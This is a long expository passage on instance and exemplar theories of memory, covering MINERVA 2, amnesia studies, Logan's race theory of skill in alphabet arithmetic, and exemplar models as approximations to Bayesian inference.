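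To simulate classification, he used a pattern as the probe and chose the category whose name best matched the name features of the echo. He then gave every stored feature a 75% chance of turning into 0 and repeated the test. Accuracy fell less on the prototypes than on the stored patterns, as it does in people. As in the context model, this happens because classifying a studied pattern relies partly on its own trace. The three-trace example shows the effect if trace 1 disappears completely. The probe (0, +1, +1, –1) now has a similarity of –1/4 to both remaining traces and returns –2/64 for the name, which has the wrong sign. The prototype's pattern (0, +1, +1, +1) has a similarity of 1/4 to both and returns +2/64, which still has the right sign.

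The simulations also produced the typicality effect, better performance on studied patterns than on equally distorted new ones, and better performance on larger categories. The model assigned 22% of the random patterns to the three-item category, 31% to the six-item category and 34% to the nine-item category. A category with more traces is more likely to have one that resembles any given probe, which explains both the higher accuracy on larger categories and the tendency to assign random patterns to them. The simulated learners forgot faster than people do, but storing six copies of each pattern brought them closer to human results. Hintzman did not try to match the size of the effects in human data, so the simulations can show at most that the effects go in the same direction.

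The accepted finding was that people who train on more varied patterns do better on new ones, but MINERVA 2 did better after training on less varied patterns (low-level distortions). Hintzman noticed that people in the original experiments had trained until they reached a set standard, so those given more varied patterns had needed many more trials. An experiment published in 1984 held the number of trials constant, and its data agreed with the model. Hintzman could also reproduce the older result by storing ten copies of each more varied pattern in the model.

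The effect of context on typicality is especially hard to explain with a fixed prototype. In a 1983 experiment, people who read about two secretaries having a drink on their morning break ranked coffee as the most typical beverage, then tea, then milk. After reading about a truck driver at a truck stop, they ranked milk above tea. Hintzman added four context features to each trace. He stored the "coffee" pattern in both contexts, the "tea" pattern only in the first and the "milk" pattern only in the second, then tested new patterns that resembled each one.

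| New pattern resembles | Correct, no context | Correct, first context | Correct, second context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Coffee" (the prototype) | 94.5% | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| "Tea" (low-level distortion) | 88.0% | 89.8% | 68.3% |
| "Milk" (high-level distortion) | 79.5% | 45.0% | 87.5% |

The order of "tea" and "milk" reverses with the context, because the context features help determine which traces respond.

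In 1981, Renée Elio and John Anderson reported a result that they thought no exemplar theory could explain. People classify a new item better when the stored items it resembles also resemble each other, as if they had noted what those items share. With a single echo, MINERVA 2 showed no reliable difference, getting 70.9% correct when the stored items were alike and 68.2% when they were not. Hintzman then fed the echo back into memory as a new probe, so that traces could reinforce similar traces. After two rounds the figures were 72.1% and 57.0%. The difference was now in the same direction as in people, but nearly all of the increase came from worse performance on the dissimilar items, so the extra rounds did little to help the model generalise.

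These results cover only learning from examples. Hintzman set aside what people learn from definitions, such as the meaning of "prime number", and assumed that the basic features, including abstract relations such as "before" and "greater than", are innate. He also did not rule out stored abstractions, because thinking about an echo is an experience and leaves a trace like any other.

### Patients who classify patterns they cannot recognise

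Hintzman's model uses one memory system both to remember individual items and to form general knowledge, but evidence from amnesia seemed to show that these depend on separate systems. In a 1993 experiment by Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire, amnesic patients and healthy people looked at 40 high-level distortions of one prototype, then judged whether each of 84 new patterns belonged to the same category. In a separate recognition test, they saw five patterns eight times each and had to tell them from five new ones. The patients classified about as well as the healthy group but were much worse at recognition. Knowlton and Squire concluded that amnesia spares a system that learns the prototype and damages another that remembers individual items. A profoundly amnesic patient, E.P., later classified as well as healthy people did but recognised patterns no better than chance.

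Nosofsky and Zaki (1998), in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, replied that poorer memory within a single system could produce the same pattern. They fitted a version of the generalized context model to the data and got a sensitivity of 5.18 for the healthy group and 2.99 for the patients. Lower sensitivity blurs the differences between traces. This greatly impairs recognition, which requires people to tell a studied pattern from a similar one, but it affects categorization less when many traces point to the same category. Nosofsky and Zaki got closely matching results from healthy people tested after a delay.

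Smith and Minda objected in 2001 that the similarity values in this model came from people who had already done the classification task. Those people might have learned the prototype and used it when they rated similarity. When Smith and Minda replaced the ratings with a measure based on how far the dots had moved, the model fit the data poorly.

Curtis (2017), in *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory*, used artificial feature lists instead of the ratings, in a descendant of MINERVA 2. He modelled amnesia by lowering $L$, the chance of copying each feature into memory, from 0.7 for healthy people to 0.2 for patients. The simulated patients did almost as well as the simulated healthy people at classification and much worse at recognition. This shows that a single store can produce the pattern, but Curtis chose the degree of distortion himself, so it doesn't show that real dot patterns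 resemble one another in the way the explanation requires. He also seems to have stored each of the five recognition patterns only once, although the participants had seen each one eight times. Hintzman's theory would store eight traces of each pattern, which would probably have improved the simulated patients' recognition.

Amnesic patients show the same pattern with artificial grammars. People who study strings of letters that follow hidden rules can afterwards sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones without being able to state the rules. Patients do this about as well as healthy people but recognise the studied strings less well. In 2010 Randall Jamieson and his colleagues reproduced this pattern by lowering $L$ in MINERVA 2, which stored only the strings. They then gave half of a group of healthy people six seconds to study each string and the other half a tenth of a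 second. Both halves judged grammar equally well, but the half with less time was worse at recognition.

It is also unclear whether patients classify normally. Most of the experiments had few patients and could easily miss a modest deficit. Zaki's 2004 meta-analysis of these experiments found that patients are reliably worse than healthy people at classification too, though the deficit is smaller than in recognition.

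None of this explains the classification score of E.P., whose recognition was at chance, but the test itself may. Of the 84 patterns in the classification test, 44 are versions of one prototype and 40 are random, so an attentive person can notice during the test that about half of the patterns look alike. Palmeri and Flanery (1999), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Perceptual Categorization and Recognition Memory*, described an experiment in which they falsely told students that dot patterns had flashed by too quickly to see during an earlier word task. The students were at chance on the recognition test but 60.4% correct at classification, close to the 59.9% scored by the amnesic patients in the 1993 experiment and the 61.1% scored by E.P. Flanery, who knew how the patterns were made but had not seen the ones in the test, took the classification test ten times and averaged 81.3%.

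In *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization*, Palmeri and Mack (2015) suggested that people can do this by holding the last few test patterns in working memory, which amnesia spares. This greatly weakens E.P.'s result as evidence for a separate category-learning system, although he may not have used the same shortcut. It also weakens the single-system reply, because a model that attributes the classification scores to memory for the studied patterns may be wrong about their cause.

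Another difficulty is that the original experiments used different patterns for the two tests. Tunney, Fernie and Astle (*An ERP Analysis of Recognition and Categorization Decisions in a Prototype-Distortion Task*, 2010) gave 63 people the same 80 test patterns. Some said which patterns they had studied and others said which belonged to the category, and both groups were equally accurate. But all the old patterns were category members and none of the new ones were, so people could pass the recognition test just by noticing which patterns looked alike. Electrical recordings from the scalp differed between the two tasks. Tunney and colleagues took this to mean that people attend to different information for the two judgements, not that they store it differently.

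### Conditioning and word meaning

Psychologists have since applied MINERVA 2 to many other tasks, including naming printed words, learning mathematical functions, making decisions and falsely remembering words that were not on a list. Some of these applications required changes to what the model stores. In 2012 Jamieson and two colleagues adapted it to associative learning, such as an animal learning that a light predicts a shock. If the animal then receives the light and a tone together, followed by the shock, it learns little about the tone. The original model would store every pairing of the tone with the shock, so the tone would later bring back the shock. The adapted version stores only the difference between what happened and what the echo predicted. Since the light already brings back the shock, the new traces contain little of the shock. Traces in this version are no longer plain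 records of events, because old memories help determine what is stored.

An instance model of word meaning keeps whole passages of text as traces. Most models that learn meanings from text give each word a single vector, or list of numbers, which averages all its uses, so a common meaning can swamp a rare one. The instance model computes a word's meaning only when given the word. Suppose it has stored ten four-word passages that contain *bank*, nine about loans and one that also contains *river*. If each word is a vector of the same length, unrelated to the others, and a trace is the sum of its words, then the probe *bank* activates all ten equally, and the river passage supplies a tenth of the echo. If the probe is *bank* and *river* together, its similarity is 0.71 to the river passage and 0.35 to each of the others. Cubing these similarities gives activations of about 0.354 and 0.044,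 so the river passage supplies 47% of the total activation. The operation closely resembles attention in transformer language models, which also mixes stored vectors.

Plain lists of features are poor at representing structure, such as who did what to whom, and Hintzman said it remained to be shown whether abstraction at recall would work with structured information. The version Curtis used partly addresses this. It represents the association of two items by circular convolution, an operation that compresses all the products of their feature values into a single list the same length as the list for one item.

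*Instance theory as a domain-general framework for cognitive psychology* (Jamieson, Johns and colleagues, 2022) proposed the approach for the whole field. Curtis's results suggest that one simple version of it will not be enough. When he applied the same model to other effects of amnesia, it reproduced the finding that patients identify briefly flashed words better if they have seen them before, even when they recognise them poorly. But it could not account for patients with the reverse pattern, who recognise words normally but don't get this benefit. It also failed on a set of tests that included completing the beginning of a word, where amnesic patients often produce a word they have recently seen without remembering that they saw it.

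## Alphabet arithmetic, where practice replaces calculation with recall

In the category experiments, people could only guess until they had seen some examples, but in alphabet arithmetic they have a reliable method from the start. They judge whether an equation such as H + 3 = K is true, which they can check by counting three letters on from H (I, J, K). Counting is an explicit inference algorithm, but it is slow, taking about a second plus 400 to 500 ms for each letter. After people have seen the same equations dozens of times, however, H + 5 takes hardly longer than H + 2, which suggests that they are remembering the answers instead of counting.

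Gordon Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that many skills become automatic as practice lets people recall answers in a single step instead of working them out. Children learning to add, for example, count at first and later know by heart that 4 + 3 is 7.

### A race between counting and memory

Logan assumed that people who attend to a problem cannot avoid storing a trace of it and retrieving the traces of earlier encounters with it. Each encounter leaves its own trace, as in MINERVA 2, but the theory does not add the traces together. They race against one another and against the counting procedure, and the person can respond as soon as any of them produces an answer. This is a form of hard retrieval, since one trace determines the response. Logan also left partial similarity out of the theory. A trace is retrieved only when its exact problem is repeated,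 so having stored H + 3 = K does not help with J + 3 = M.

Practice adds memory traces without changing the counting or the speed of any one trace. Responses get faster because the fastest of many traces is likely to be quicker than the fastest of a few. Each new trace helps less than the one before, because the faster the current best time is, the less likely a new trace is to beat it.

This pattern of shrinking gains matches a regularity that psychologists had found in tasks from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems. The power law of practice gives the time $T$ needed after $N$ rounds of practice as

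$$T = a + bN^{-k}$$

where $a$ is the shortest possible time, $b$ is how much time practice can save, and $k$ is the rate of learning. Other theories could produce such a curve, but Logan derived it from the race. Suppose that the time to retrieve a single trace follows a Weibull distribution, a family of curves that includes the lopsided shape typical of human response times. The probability that the trace has not yet arrived at time $t$ is

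$$P(T > t) = e^{-(t/s)^c}$$

where $s$ sets the scale and $c$ the shape. The fastest of $n$ independent traces is still missing at time $t$ only if all of them are, so the probabilities multiply:

$$P(T_{\min} > t) = \left[e^{-(t/s)^c}\right]^n = e^{-n(t/s)^c} = e^{-\left(t/(s\,n^{-1/c})\right)^c}$$

The time for the fastest of $n$ traces follows the original distribution with its scale multiplied by $n^{-1/c}$, so the mean and standard deviation are multiplied by that factor too. If $c$ is 2 and one trace takes 1,000 ms on average, the fastest of four averages 500 ms and the fastest of sixteen averages 250 ms. The standard deviation falls from 523 ms to 261 ms and then 131 ms. No other theory of skill at the time predicted that the mean and standard deviation would fall at the same rate.

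There is a mathematical reason for using the Weibull distribution. Under fairly general conditions, the smallest of many independent positive numbers tends towards the Weibull, much as the average of many independent numbers tends towards the normal distribution. *Shapes of Reaction-Time Distributions and Shapes of Learning Curves* (Logan, 1992) therefore tested a stricter prediction, that the shape of the distribution of response times determines the steepness of the learning curve. The results mostly agreed with this prediction in 12 data sets from two experiments.

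Counting also competes in the race, and the derivation might not hold if its finishing times are distributed differently from those of the traces. In the simplest case, with $c$ equal to 1 and counting as fast on average as a single trace, counting wins against $n$ traces with probability $1/(n+1)$. It wins half the time against one trace and a tenth of the time against nine. Logan simulated races with faster, slower and more variable algorithms, and power curves still fitted the results closely.

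### Twelve sessions of practice

Logan's alphabet experiment used ten letters, either A to J or K to T. Each letter appeared with each of the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5, once in a true equation and once in a false one, which made 80 problems. People saw each problem six times in a session for 12 sessions, or 72 times. Average response times ranged from 4.3 seconds down to 0.8 seconds over the training.

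Power curves with the same rate for the mean and the standard deviation fitted the +2, +3 and +4 problems reasonably well. The curve for +5 broke at about the 24th presentation, after which people learned faster. Several said they had deliberately memorised these problems because they were the hardest. Logan tried the task himself and remembered G + 5 = L by his own initials. Fitting separate curves before and after the break reduced the typical error for true +5 equations from 206 ms to 90 ms. The strict theory cannot explain such a break, because memorising on purpose is a change of method, and the race involves no decision about method.

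The clearest evidence of recall came from the thirteenth session of an experiment that Logan and Klapp (1991) later described in full in *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*. After twelve sessions of practice on one half of the alphabet, people judged equations from the other half. By the end of training, each extra letter had added almost nothing to their response times. With the new letters it added about 400 ms, as it does for beginners, so practice had not made them fast at counting in general.

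Logan found similar learning in a much faster task, deciding whether four letters spell an English word. Over 16 presentations of the same ten nonwords, the fitted response time fell from about 700 to 530 ms, while times for new items improved only slightly. In a second experiment, which mixed old and new items, people responded faster to repeated nonwords than to new words. Nonwords aren't in anyone's vocabulary, so the advantage must come from seeing them earlier in the experiment.

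These results show that learning is tied to particular items, but a single record that grows stronger with each repetition would explain them equally well. To look for separate traces, Logan had some people alternate between judging whether strings were words and whether the same strings were pronounceable, while others answered one question throughout. Among people who started with the word question, those who switched benefited less from repetition but estimated how often each string had appeared just as accurately as those who never switched. If conflicting answers cancelled out in a single strength, the people who switched should have lost track of the frequencies too. Logan acknowledged that a theory with both a strength and separate traces could account for the results, though he thought the strength would then be unnecessary.

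### Race or choice

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, accepted that practice replaces calculation with recall but denied that the two run in parallel until one finishes. On his account, a person can complete only one retrieval at a time. The recalled answer competes with the first step of the calculation, and whichever becomes active enough first suppresses the other. He also proposed that practice strengthens a single record of each problem, where Logan had proposed many separate traces, but his experiments did not test that difference directly.

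If people use one method or the other on each trial, the average time is a mixture of the two. If calculating always takes 4 seconds and recalling always takes 1 second, then when people recall on half the trials, the mean is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.5 seconds, even though neither method's time varies. Variability should therefore stay high in the middle of the shift and drop once people nearly always recall. The race model instead predicts that the mean and standard deviation will both decline smoothly from the start.

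Rickard tested this with an invented operation. To solve 4 # 17, a person subtracts 4 from 17, adds 1 to get 14, and adds that to 17 to get 31. Students practised each of 12 such problems about 90 times, and on a third of the trials they reported whether they had calculated, recalled the answer or done something else. By about the 60th exposure they were recalling nearly every time. In 90 of the 216 combinations of person and problem, the student calculated on every trial up to a certain point and recalled the answer on every trial after that.

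Neither the times for all trials together nor their standard deviations followed the power law. The points departed systematically from the best-fitting curves, as they had in Logan's +5 data. When Rickard separated the trials by the method students reported using, each set followed its own power curve. One student never changed to recall. His times followed a single smooth power curve, and he went from being among the fastest at the beginning to being the slowest at the end.

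The results of the alphabet version are even harder to reconcile with a race between counting and recall. Rickard trained 21 people on problems that added 3, 5 or 7. In a race, people should give up counting sooner on +7 than on +3, because counting takes longer on +7. But over the whole of practice, they reported recalling the answer on 79.4% of +3 trials, 79.1% of +5 trials and 79.9% of +7 trials. Rickard's theory predicts these nearly equal rates, because only the first step of counting competes with recall, and that step is the same size in every problem.

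People's own reports are less decisive. In 1991 Brian Compton and Logan asked people after some alphabet problems whether they had counted, remembered or done both at once. They chose counting on 20% of these trials, remembering on 56% and both on 24%. The "both" answers came mainly in the middle of the shift from counting to remembering, and response times on those trials lay between the other two, as expected if the two processes race. In a follow-up with eight possible answers, reports of doing both at once fell to 9%, and about half of the people never gave one. Rickard suspected that people had answered "both" on trials they could not describe. That is plausible, but he sorted his own trials using reports that had no option for doing both. The equal shares of recall for +3, +5 and +7 also depend on those reports, though the bends in the overall curves do not.

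Experiments on doing two things at once also favour the view that people choose between calculating and recalling. Harold Pashler and his colleagues found that people select responses one at a time even in very simple tasks, such as judging whether a tone is high or low while making a decision about a letter. The same bottleneck appeared when one of the tasks was to recall a learned word. Logan's theory could still be right if recall in those experiments was not yet automatic, and Rickard noted that nobody had tested this with thoroughly practised memories.

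Averaging across people can hide the shift from calculation to recall. In mental multiplication experiments by Lynne Reder, Frank Ritter and others, people saw problems such as 45 × 27 and had 850 ms to choose between recalling the answer and working it out. A single power curve fitted the average speed-up almost perfectly, but for individuals, separate curves for recall and calculation predicted the times better in all 46 comparisons. People also switched methods two or three times across trials of a typical problem. Because they had to pick one method on each trial, the experiments cannot show whether recall and calculation could have run at the same time.

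The same thing happens when the new method is a better way to calculate. The psychologist James Staszewski trained a student known as G.G. in mental multiplication for more than 600 sessions. After the 500th, he taught G.G. a technique that worked only for two-digit multipliers. Using separate curves for the old and new techniques improved the fit in all eight conditions where the technique applied, but in only four of the ten where it did not. The power law seems to describe practice with a particular method, whether that method is recall or calculation.

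### What carries over to new problems

Rickard's students also took a test that mixed the practised problems with new ones and with reversed versions of the practised ones. For example, someone who had learned 4 # 17 = 31 had to find the missing number in 4 # _ = 31. The students made errors on 2.4% of the practised problems, 25.0% of the reversed ones and 28.4% of the new ones. They reported calculating on most of the reversed and new problems, so knowing a fact in one direction was of little or no use in the other.

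Rickard and Bourne (1996) proposed a similar limit for ordinary multiplication. In their model, the same problem in a different layout calls up the same memory, but 4 × 7 = _ and 4 × _ = 28 call up different ones. However, Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) cite an alphabet-arithmetic study by Mitchell Rabinowitz and Noah Goldberg in which people could use their knowledge of repeated problems in both directions. People's ability to use a remembered problem in reverse may therefore depend on the task or on how they learned it.

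Practice did bring some gains on new problems. Rickard's students needed about 13 seconds per problem at first. By the time they were giving up calculation, calculating took them about 3.6 seconds on the practised problems, while new problems at the start of the test took about 8 seconds. Some of the improvement was thus general, perhaps because students no longer had to consult the written instructions, and some was specific to the practised problems. Logan's strict theory allows neither kind of speed-up in calculation, since it holds the speed of the algorithm constant.

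Some apparent general skill may come from shared steps. Campbell and Chen's *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition* describes alphabet experiments in which practising B + 3 made people much faster on B + 2 and B + 1, which they had not practised. Counting from B to E passes through C and D, the answers to the two easier problems, so practising B + 3 also rehearses them. This need not contradict the result of Logan's thirteenth session, because the two halves of the alphabet shared steps only near their boundary. Someone trained on A to J who counts out J + 5 = O also rehearses K + 2 = M, but gets no practice at counting on from O or any later letter.

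Campbell and Chen used this effect to test whether adults count when they do ordinary addition. Some researchers think that skilled adults still solve sums such as 4 + 3 by counting, but too quickly to notice. If so, practising 4 + 3 should speed up 4 + 2 and 4 + 1, but it did not in three experiments with 108 people. The result favours recall, although adults who have been counting since childhood might have little speed left to gain. In other work on simple arithmetic, researchers have found that practice helps with new problems only when one rule covers them all, such as 0 + N = N or 1 × N = N.

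The shift to recall is also less common than the average curves suggest. In two later alphabet-arithmetic experiments, only 6 of 19 people and 7 of 21 showed the sudden improvement on the largest number. For the others, each added letter still took extra time at the end of training, so they may only have learned to count faster. In a replication of another of Logan's tasks, in which people report how many dots are in a pattern, half of the participants never became automatic and a third showed no transition at all.

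The people who switched from counting to recall did so only on repeated problems, and they recalled answers they had first found by counting. A child who knows the sums of single digits still needs a procedure to add 58 and 67, but can recall 8 + 7 instead of counting. School arithmetic depends on this combination of recall and procedure, and researchers have looked for something like it in language models.

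Counting through the alphabet also uses recall. To get from H to I, a person must remember which letter comes next, and Rickard treated every step of a calculation as the same kind of retrieval as recalling the final answer. In his theory, calculating and remembering therefore differ only in the number and order of retrievals. The theory does not explain how the retrievals are kept in order. Someone counting from H to K must keep track of the current letter and the number of steps left, and stop at the right moment. Rickard assumed that the right information is available for each step.

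## How weighted recall can approximate probabilistic inference

In alphabet arithmetic, people could recall an answer only after they had worked it out or seen it, but many everyday questions have no stored answer. Suppose a friend is 105 minutes into a film and you want to guess its total length. Probability theory gives a standard method for making the best guess. Shi, Griffiths, Feldman and colleagues (2010) showed in *Exemplar models as a mechanism for performing Bayesian inference* that you can get close to that guess by recalling other films and weighting them correctly. This is the strongest argument that retrieval can produce the answers reasoning would, because here the right answer is known and can be compared with the one from recall.

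### Bayes' rule and seven remembered films

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after someone has seen data $d$:

$$p(h \mid d) = \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(d \mid h')\,p(h')}$$

The prior, $p(h)$, is the probability of the hypothesis before the data arrive. The likelihood, $p(d \mid h)$, is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The result, $p(h \mid d)$, is the posterior.

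Suppose your friend owns only two films, one 110 minutes long and the other 180, and watches them equally often. If you arrive at a random moment during a film, the chance that it is in its 105th minute is 1 in 110 for the short film and 1 in 180 for the long one. The priors are equal, so the posterior probability of the short film is (1/110) / (1/110 + 1/180), or about 0.62.

Real films come in many lengths, and to apply the rule exactly, you would need to know how common each length is. You can approximate the answer using films you remember. Suppose you remember films that lasted 90, 95, 100, 110, 120, 150 and 180 minutes. You would ignore those shorter than 105 minutes, since your friend can't be watching them, and weight each of the others by 1 divided by its length.

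| Remembered film | Weight | Share of total weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 minutes | 0.0091 | 31% | 31% |
| 120 minutes | 0.0083 | 28% | 59% |
| 150 minutes | 0.0067 | 22% | 81% |
| 180 minutes | 0.0056 | 19% | 100% |

The running total passes one half at 120 minutes, so 120 is the median and the best guess. The weighted average is 135, but a few very long films can pull an average up, so the median is safer. You don't need to know how common each length is, because common lengths turn up more often among the films you remember.

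### Why the shortcut works

The proof relies on importance sampling, a technique that statisticians use to average over a distribution when they can only draw samples from a different one. Suppose you want the average value of some quantity $f(h)$ under the posterior. If you could draw hypotheses from the posterior, you would simply average $f$ over them. Your memories come from the prior instead, so multiply and divide by the prior:

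$$E[f \mid d] = \sum_h f(h)\,p(h \mid d) = \sum_h f(h)\,\frac{p(h \mid d)}{p(h)}\,p(h)$$

The right-hand side is an average under the prior, with each hypothesis weighted by the ratio of posterior to prior. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is $p(d \mid h)/p(d)$, where $p(d)$ is the denominator of the rule. For $m$ samples $h_1, \dots, h_m$ from the prior,

$$E[f \mid d] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_j f(h_j)\,\frac{p(d \mid h_j)}{p(d)}$$

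The same samples also provide an estimate of $p(d)$, since it is the average likelihood under the prior. Substituting that estimate gives

$$E[f \mid d] \approx \frac{\sum_j f(h_j)\,p(d \mid h_j)}{\sum_j p(d \mid h_j)}$$

Memory-based theories share this averaging formula, so an exemplar model computes an approximate Bayesian answer if its memories are random samples from the prior and its similarity function is proportional to the likelihood. If $f$ is 1 for members of category A and 0 for everything else, the formula becomes the choice rule of the context model. In the film example, $f$ is 1 for films longer than some length, and the median is the length at which the formula gives one half.

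Both conditions are plausible in perception. A listener remembers a sample of the speech sounds around her. If noise distorts each sound a little, the likelihood falls with the distance between the intended and heard sounds, as similarity does in exemplar models. Averaging the remembered sounds then shifts what she hears towards the common ones. People do perceive vowels this way, hearing those near the centre of a category as closer together than they are. In simulations by Shi and colleagues, ten remembered sounds per person produced this effect, and 50 closely matched the data from 18 listeners.

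In the film example, the weights measure how well each remembered film would explain what you see, not how closely it resembles it. A 104-minute film gets no weight although it is only a minute away from the observation, while a 180-minute film counts. To set the weights, you must know that you arrived at a random moment. If your friend had called you in to watch the ending, 1 divided by length would be the wrong weight. Memory supplies the prior, but you have to work out the likelihood some other way. Shi and colleagues accept that the likelihood has no natural interpretation as similarity in the general case.

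### Few memories and biased ones

The approximation can fail badly when you have few memories to draw on. If you can recall only two of the seven films, chosen at random, there is a one in seven chance that both are shorter than 105 minutes, which leaves the formula nothing to average. In that case, Shi and colleagues had their simulated people guess that the film was about to end. A small store is also too coarse for unusual observations. From 150 minutes up to 180, the only longer film you remember is the 180-minute one, so your guess never changes. The approximation is generally good when the data are only mildly informative, so that the posterior overlaps the prior, and poor when the data are surprising, because one or two memories then get nearly all the weight.

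Extra memories do not help if they are biased. Suppose you have watched the 180-minute film four times and each viewing left its own trace, as Hintzman and Logan assumed. The median moves from 120 to 150 minutes. Importance sampling corrects this by dividing each memory's weight by how over-represented it is. Counting each of the four traces as a quarter brings the guess back to 120. But you need to know how your memory is skewed, and someone who knows about plane crashes from the news may have little idea how many uneventful flights went unreported.

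### Guesses about films, cakes and pharaohs

People's guesses about everyday quantities are often close to the Bayesian ones. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 students to predict totals from partial amounts, such as a film's final takings from what it had made so far. Each student made one guess about each of five kinds of quantity, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected the true distributions from public records. The best guess depends on the distribution. Most men live to around 75, so that is a good guess for a man of 18 or 39. Film takings vary widely, and the best guess is about one and a half times what the film has made so far, such as $60 million for a film that has made $40 million. The students' median guesses for life spans, film lengths, film takings, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives were indistinguishable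 from the Bayesian predictions.

Students' guesses about the reigns of pharaohs were too high. The best rule is to add about 6.5 years to the time a pharaoh has already ruled. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years, while the distribution fitted to the historical record has a median of about 16. Someone who believes the typical reign was 30 years should add about 12, which closely matches the original guesses. The students may have reasoned by analogy with modern monarchs, in which case they correctly weighted biased memories.

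Shi and colleagues simulated groups of 50 people who made these predictions from 5, 10 or 50 remembered cases. They measured how far each group's median guess was from the human median, then scaled the errors and summed them over seven kinds of quantity. Exact Bayesian inference had an error of 6.26. The simulated groups had errors of 8.30 with 5 memories, 7.09 with 10 and 6.68 with 50. When the simulated people kept recalling cases until they had 50 that were long enough to be possible, the error was 6.10, slightly lower than for exact inference.

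These are medians over many people, and a crowd can be accurate even if its members know little. In 2008 the psychologists Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei proposed that each student might remember just two cases and answer with the smallest one that exceeded the number in the question. This model fitted the group data well.

Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, tested whether people rely on only a few remembered examples by asking 35 people for 20 guesses about each quantity. After each guess, the computer picked a random number between zero and that guess and asked again. If you remember only two films, of 110 and 150 minutes, and are first asked to guess the length of a film that has been running for 105 minutes, you answer 110. Every later question is about a minute no later than 110, so you keep answering 110. Someone who draws each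 guess at random from the posterior will give varied answers, which over many rounds follow the true distribution of film lengths.

In the last ten rounds, people still varied their guesses with the number in the question rather than settling on one answer. Their guesses about film takings rose by 86 cents on average for each extra dollar in the question, and their guesses about pharaohs by 0.82 years for each extra year. The slopes were much smaller for life spans and film lengths, but Bayesian guesses also barely change for these until the number in the question nears the average. The two-case model predicted the overall distribution of guesses slightly better than the Bayesian model for poems and life spans, but much worse for film takings and pharaohs.

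The experiment rules out any model in which a person relies on the same few cases every time, but people could still have a large store of cases, recall a few different ones for each question, and weight each by 1 divided by its length. As Lewandowsky and colleagues note, this would look the same as exact Bayesian inference in their experiment, so the results cannot show whether people remember many films or have an abstract idea of how film lengths vary.

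Better evidence that people use individual memories comes from an experiment in which they saw a schematic fish and then reproduced its width from memory. They made narrow fish too wide and wide fish too narrow. For widths that follow a bell curve, exact Bayesian inference predicts that this error grows steadily with distance from the average, but people's errors shrank again for the most extreme fish. Shi and colleagues simulated the task using a memory of the last few fish. The simulated errors also shrank for the most extreme fish, because few recent fish were similar enough to pull the estimates towards the average. The simulated errors correlated with people's at 0.91 when the simulation stored one earlier fish and 0.83 when it stored all of them.

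Stored cases can be general concepts as well as events. In the number game, people learn that certain numbers belong to an unknown set and judge which other numbers from 1 to 100 do too. The Bayesian model of the game considers 6,412 possible sets, such as even numbers, primes and intervals. Shi and colleagues found that a random sample of 50 of these sets was enough to give answers much like those of eight human participants. But when the examples were 81, 25, 4 and 36, all the human participants recognised square numbers, while some simulated people missed the pattern because their sample didn't include that set. Someone must already have formed the concepts being sampled, so the simulation shows how a mind might choose among rules with little computation, but it doesn't show that the mind can do without rules.

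### Recognising a dog and reasoning about it

Evan Heit and Brett Hayes looked for a shared process more directly by using the same pictures to test recognition memory and induction, which is drawing plausible conclusions that the evidence does not guarantee. People either memorised pictures of large dogs or learned that all the dogs in them had "beta cells". They then saw old and new dogs and said which ones they had seen before or which ones had beta cells. Across the test pictures, the rates of "yes" answers in the two tasks had an average correlation of 0.86.

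Hayes, Heit and Rotello (2014), in *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*, repeated this with 80 students and put a coloured frame around each picture. Ten dogs appeared for two seconds each, and a test with 44 pictures followed a minute later. For half the test pictures, the frames were consistent with the dogs, so that old dogs had their old frames and new dogs had new ones. The students answered "yes" to these pictures at the following rates:

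| Task | Studied dogs | New large dogs | New small and medium dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 76% | 32% | 12% |
| Induction | 81% | 57% | 35% |

For the other half, the researchers gave old dogs new frames and new dogs old frames. This made it harder to tell old dogs from new ones in both tasks, although a frame has no bearing on whether a dog has beta cells. Across pictures, the correlation between the tasks was 0.94 with consistent frames and 0.95 with reversed ones.

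One exemplar model, called GEN-EX, accounts for both tasks. It starts from the total similarity $F$ of a test picture to all the studied ones, the quantity that Nosofsky used for recognition, and turns it into the probability of a "yes":

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{F}{F + \beta}$$

$\beta$ sets how readily people say yes. Similarity falls off with distance as in the generalized context model, and the distances come from people's similarity ratings. With consistent frames, the sensitivity $c$ was 3.37 for recognition and 2.31 for induction, so a studied dog one unit away counts nearly three times as much in induction as in recognition. The predictions correlated 0.91 with the data.

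The high correlations between the tasks are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test pictures ranged from dogs people had studied to dogs of an obviously different size, and almost any theory would predict more "yes" answers to the studied dogs in both tasks. The effect of the frames is stronger evidence, because a person who reasoned about biology would ignore them. Memory may also depend on inference. In *A Framework for Predicting Memory Errors with a Bayesian Model*, DeStefano, Brady and Vul argue that memory errors depend on the whole set of remembered items and treat them as a form of Bayesian generalisation.

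Beta cells mean little to most people, so they have nothing but overall similarity to go on. Hayes and Heit (2013), in *How similar are recognition memory and inductive reasoning?*, tried more meaningful properties with 140 students. Everyone studied ten aquatic mammals, such as whales, seals and a beaver. One group memorised them, while the others learned that the animals shared an unexplained "property X", an enzyme that helps to make the body covering water-resistant, or an enzyme in breast milk. The rates of "yes" answers to new animals show that people used what they knew about the property:

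| Task | Aquatic mammals | Other aquatic animals | Land mammals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 25% | 1% | 0% |
| Property X | 72% | 32% | 5% |
| Water-resistance enzyme | 77% | 46% | 5% |
| Breast-milk enzyme | 69% | 6% | 22% |

GEN-EX could fit these results only when the researchers gave it separate ratings of how similar the animals were overall, in their ability to live in water, and in how they reproduce. For the breast-milk enzyme, the best fit put all the weight on reproduction. The model allows the weights to vary in this way, but the researchers found them by fitting the model to the answers. It therefore doesn't explain how a person who reads "breast milk" knows that reproduction matters and swimming doesn't, which is arguably where the reasoning happens.

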